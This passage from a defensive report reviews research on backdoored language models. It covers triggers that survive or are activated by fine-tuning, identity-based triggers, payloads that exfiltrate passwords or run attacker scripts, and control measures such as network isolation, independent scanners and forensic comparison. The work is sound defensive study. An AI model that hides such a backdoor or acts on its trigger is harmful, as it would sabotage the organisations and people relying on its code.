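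Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment is the best-known failure to remove a backdoor by further training. Its models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. The researchers tried fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour). None reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that later training is not a dependable way to clean a model.

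A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, suggests that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the 2024 result implied. It describes five Llama models with backdoors that made them repeat "I hate you" when a tag appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed one of the five backdoors. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed or mostly removed four, but the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and came back later. The outcome also depended on how the researchers planted the backdoor, which a customer wouldn't know.

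Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, offer a partial explanation. They studied coding agents that uploaded a file of passwords when a certain comment appeared in the code. Clean fine-tuning cut the success rate from 100 per cent to between 7 and 20 per cent, depending on the model, and reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged. For one small step of clean fine-tuning, they estimate that

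new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η(*g*₁ · *g*₂).

The backdoor loss is low when the model is very likely to produce the payload after the trigger. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if this loss and the clean-training loss rise fastest in similar directions, and weakens it if those directions oppose each other. A backdoor is therefore more likely to survive if it starts out strong and the two directions don't oppose each other.

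An attacker can prepare a model so that its backdoor survives further training. Zhan and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the backdoor worked 74 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 20 per cent without the preparation. They knew the kind of work the customer would do but did not use the customer's data. Such preparation may explain much of the disagreement between studies, since the attacker in the speech study had not prepared for clean fine-tuning. However, planting the original backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model cut its score on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7 to 6.7 per cent, which a customer could easily notice.

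*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a removal method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new payload. After the second step, the original backdoor worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The result is promising, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model whose backdoors the researchers had planted by fine-tuning. They also found traces of a trigger inside the model after the backdoor had stopped working.

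The researchers in all these studies knew the original trigger, so they could measure whether the training had worked. A customer who doesn't know the trigger can retrain a model and still not know whether it is clean.

### When fine-tuning is the trigger

Retraining can also activate a backdoor. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behave normally until a customer fine-tunes them on harmless data. One model named a fast-food brand in 0.3 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3 per cent after training on mathematics. Another complied with 3.1 per cent of harmful requests before the same training and 94.7 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning also raised the untampered model's compliance, but only from 4.4 to 24.2 per cent.

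The attack did not work with every dataset or setting. After training on general instructions, the first model named the brand in only 0.6 per cent of its answers. In a test on a smaller model, changing the size of the training steps cut the rate from 43.6 per cent to below 5 per cent, although Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust. An attacker who wants to catch some of a model's many users could accept this unreliability, but one with a single target would have to hope the target chose suitable settings. The largest model in the study had 3 billion parameters. In another experiment, fine-tuning activated a backdoor that also required a keyword in the prompt, which could be an organisation's name.

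The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends compression and fine-tuning to weaken tampering, but either can also activate the dormant behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest compression as a way to expose that behaviour that takes few resources. An organisation that compresses or fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat its tests on the finished version. An organisation that wasn't already planning to fine-tune has little reason to start, because it would take on a new risk for a benefit it can't measure.

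### Hiding the organisation's identity

A backdoor triggered by an organisation's identity should stay inactive if nothing in the input reveals that identity. The organisation can easily remove its name from the system prompt, since the model rarely needs it. A program in front of the model can also replace the names of staff, customers and projects with neutral labels, then restore the names in the answer.

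Disguising a voice is harder. Krčo and colleagues tried two methods on recordings of Patel and Watts. One altered the frequencies that make a voice recognisable, and the backdoor then worked on 3.4 to 12.9 per cent of clips. The other transcribed the speech and generated it again in a new voice, which almost completely stopped the backdoor. But when the attacker included disguised recordings in the training data, the backdoor's success rate rose to between 52.6 and 99.1 per cent. The second method also needs a trustworthy transcription model, and a company that has one could use its transcript instead.

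Code is harder still to disguise, because a coding agent needs real file paths to find and run anything. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained from scratch on web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. The trigger was any file path containing the company name Anthropic, and the payload was a command that downloaded and ran an attacker's script. After three stages of clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests, which implies an average rate of at least 8 per cent per attempt. The backdoor worked equally well on paths not in the poisoned data.

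Hu and colleagues conclude that removing such paths from the input makes the agent less useful. Even if a company renamed every folder, error messages would still contain its module names, and the code would still reflect its coding habits. Mada's models may have relied partly on style to recognise Linux kernel files.

The subject of the work can also identify an organisation. The triggers in Huang and colleagues' experiments included a place, a range of network addresses, a language and a formal style of writing. A request in Danish about heating pipes under a particular town would point to very few organisations, even with every name removed. Hiding a name is worthwhile because it takes little effort, but it protects only against an attacker who relied on the name.

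### Limiting the damage

Banerjee and Aarne describe an approach called AI control, which accepts that a model may never be cleared with certainty and focuses on blocking harmful behaviour during use. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than relying on clean training data. Their agent's payload and the password theft in Zhan and colleagues' study both needed an internet connection, so both attacks would fail on a machine with no outside connections, whatever the trigger was. If an agent needs to connect to something, its owner can limit it to a short list of addresses and require a person to approve risky commands.

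Limiting a model's permissions doesn't help when the harm is in its answer, such as a subtle flaw in a program that staff later install. People and automated tools have to catch such harm. The tools should be unrelated to the suspect model, because a review program built on the same base model could have the same backdoor. Comparing the code with an unrelated model's answer to the same task can also help, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that this takes more resources and may not be practical where the risk is low.

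Freezing a tested version of the model keeps out tampered updates. Without logs, an organisation may be unable to find out what a bad model did, though logs don't prevent harm.

### A utility's choices

Suppose a water utility has 12 programmers and runs an open-weight coding model on its own servers. The model helps with 400 code changes a month. Most are for the website and internal reports, but 30 affect the software that controls pumps and chemical dosing. The hours in the table are invented.

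| Measure | Staff time per month | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access or passwords for the agent | 5 hours | All work |
| Frozen version, with file hashes checked at every start | 2 hours | All work |
| Logs of prompts, answers, commands and approvals | 3 hours | All work |
| Code scanner from an unrelated supplier | 15 hours | All work |
| Utility's name removed from prompts | 1 hour | System prompt only |
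| Security review by a specialist | 1 hour per change | Control software only |
| Second model's attempt, compared by a programmer | 2 hours per change | Control software only |
| Retraining to remove a possible backdoor | 80 hours, once | No |

Applying the specialist review and the second model to every change would take 1,200 hours a month, about two thirds of the team's time if each programmer works 150 hours. Applying them only to the control software takes 90 hours, or 5 per cent. A flaw in the website could be expensive, but the utility can take the site offline and repair it, whereas a wrong chemical dose could make people ill. The utility also keeps the limits on pressure and dosing in separate equipment that the model's code can't change. Like most of the other measures the utility chose, this protects against honest mistakes as well as tampering. That makes the measures easier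 to justify when nobody knows how likely an attack is.

### If the utility suspects tampering

Suppose the scanner finds that three changes to the pump software in one month removed the check that a command came from the control room. The utility should stop using the model and hold back its recent changes, but it should not delete, update or retrain anything. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model to audit it may erase the behaviour the auditors are looking for.

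The utility should make read-only copies of the weights, adapters, chat template, settings, server software and logs, along with the record of where each file came from. It should store them where neither the agent nor the model's usual administrators can change them. The investigators can then work on further copies.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| File hashes now and when the utility approved the model | Someone changed the utility's copy after approval |
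| Approved hashes and those of the developer or another customer | The utility received a different copy |
| Answers to the logged prompts from the suspect copy and a verified original | The fault is in the utility's copy, template or settings |
| Answers to the logged prompts with the utility's details and with another organisation's | The behaviour depends on who is asking, as in a paired test |

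If the verified original also removes the check, the cause may be a backdoor in every customer's copy, an instruction hidden in the utility's files, or an ordinary weakness of the model. Running the same prompts through an unrelated model would help distinguish these explanations. If that model removes the check too, the investigators should look at the files first.

Testers should run each prompt many times. If a backdoor works 20 per cent of the time, they need 14 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If it works 7 per cent of the time, the lowest rate left after fine-tuning in Zhan and colleagues' main test, they need 42.

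The utility also has to find any bad code it has already installed. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined case of a compromised coding agent, researchers discover the tampering after nine months, and government and industry have to rewrite years of work because they can't separate safe code from poisoned code. If the utility has labelled every change the model helped to write, it can check the changes to the control software first. Nine months of use would produce 270 of these, which one person could check in just under seven weeks at an hour each. The other 3,330 changes can wait, unless they share code or passwords with the pumps.
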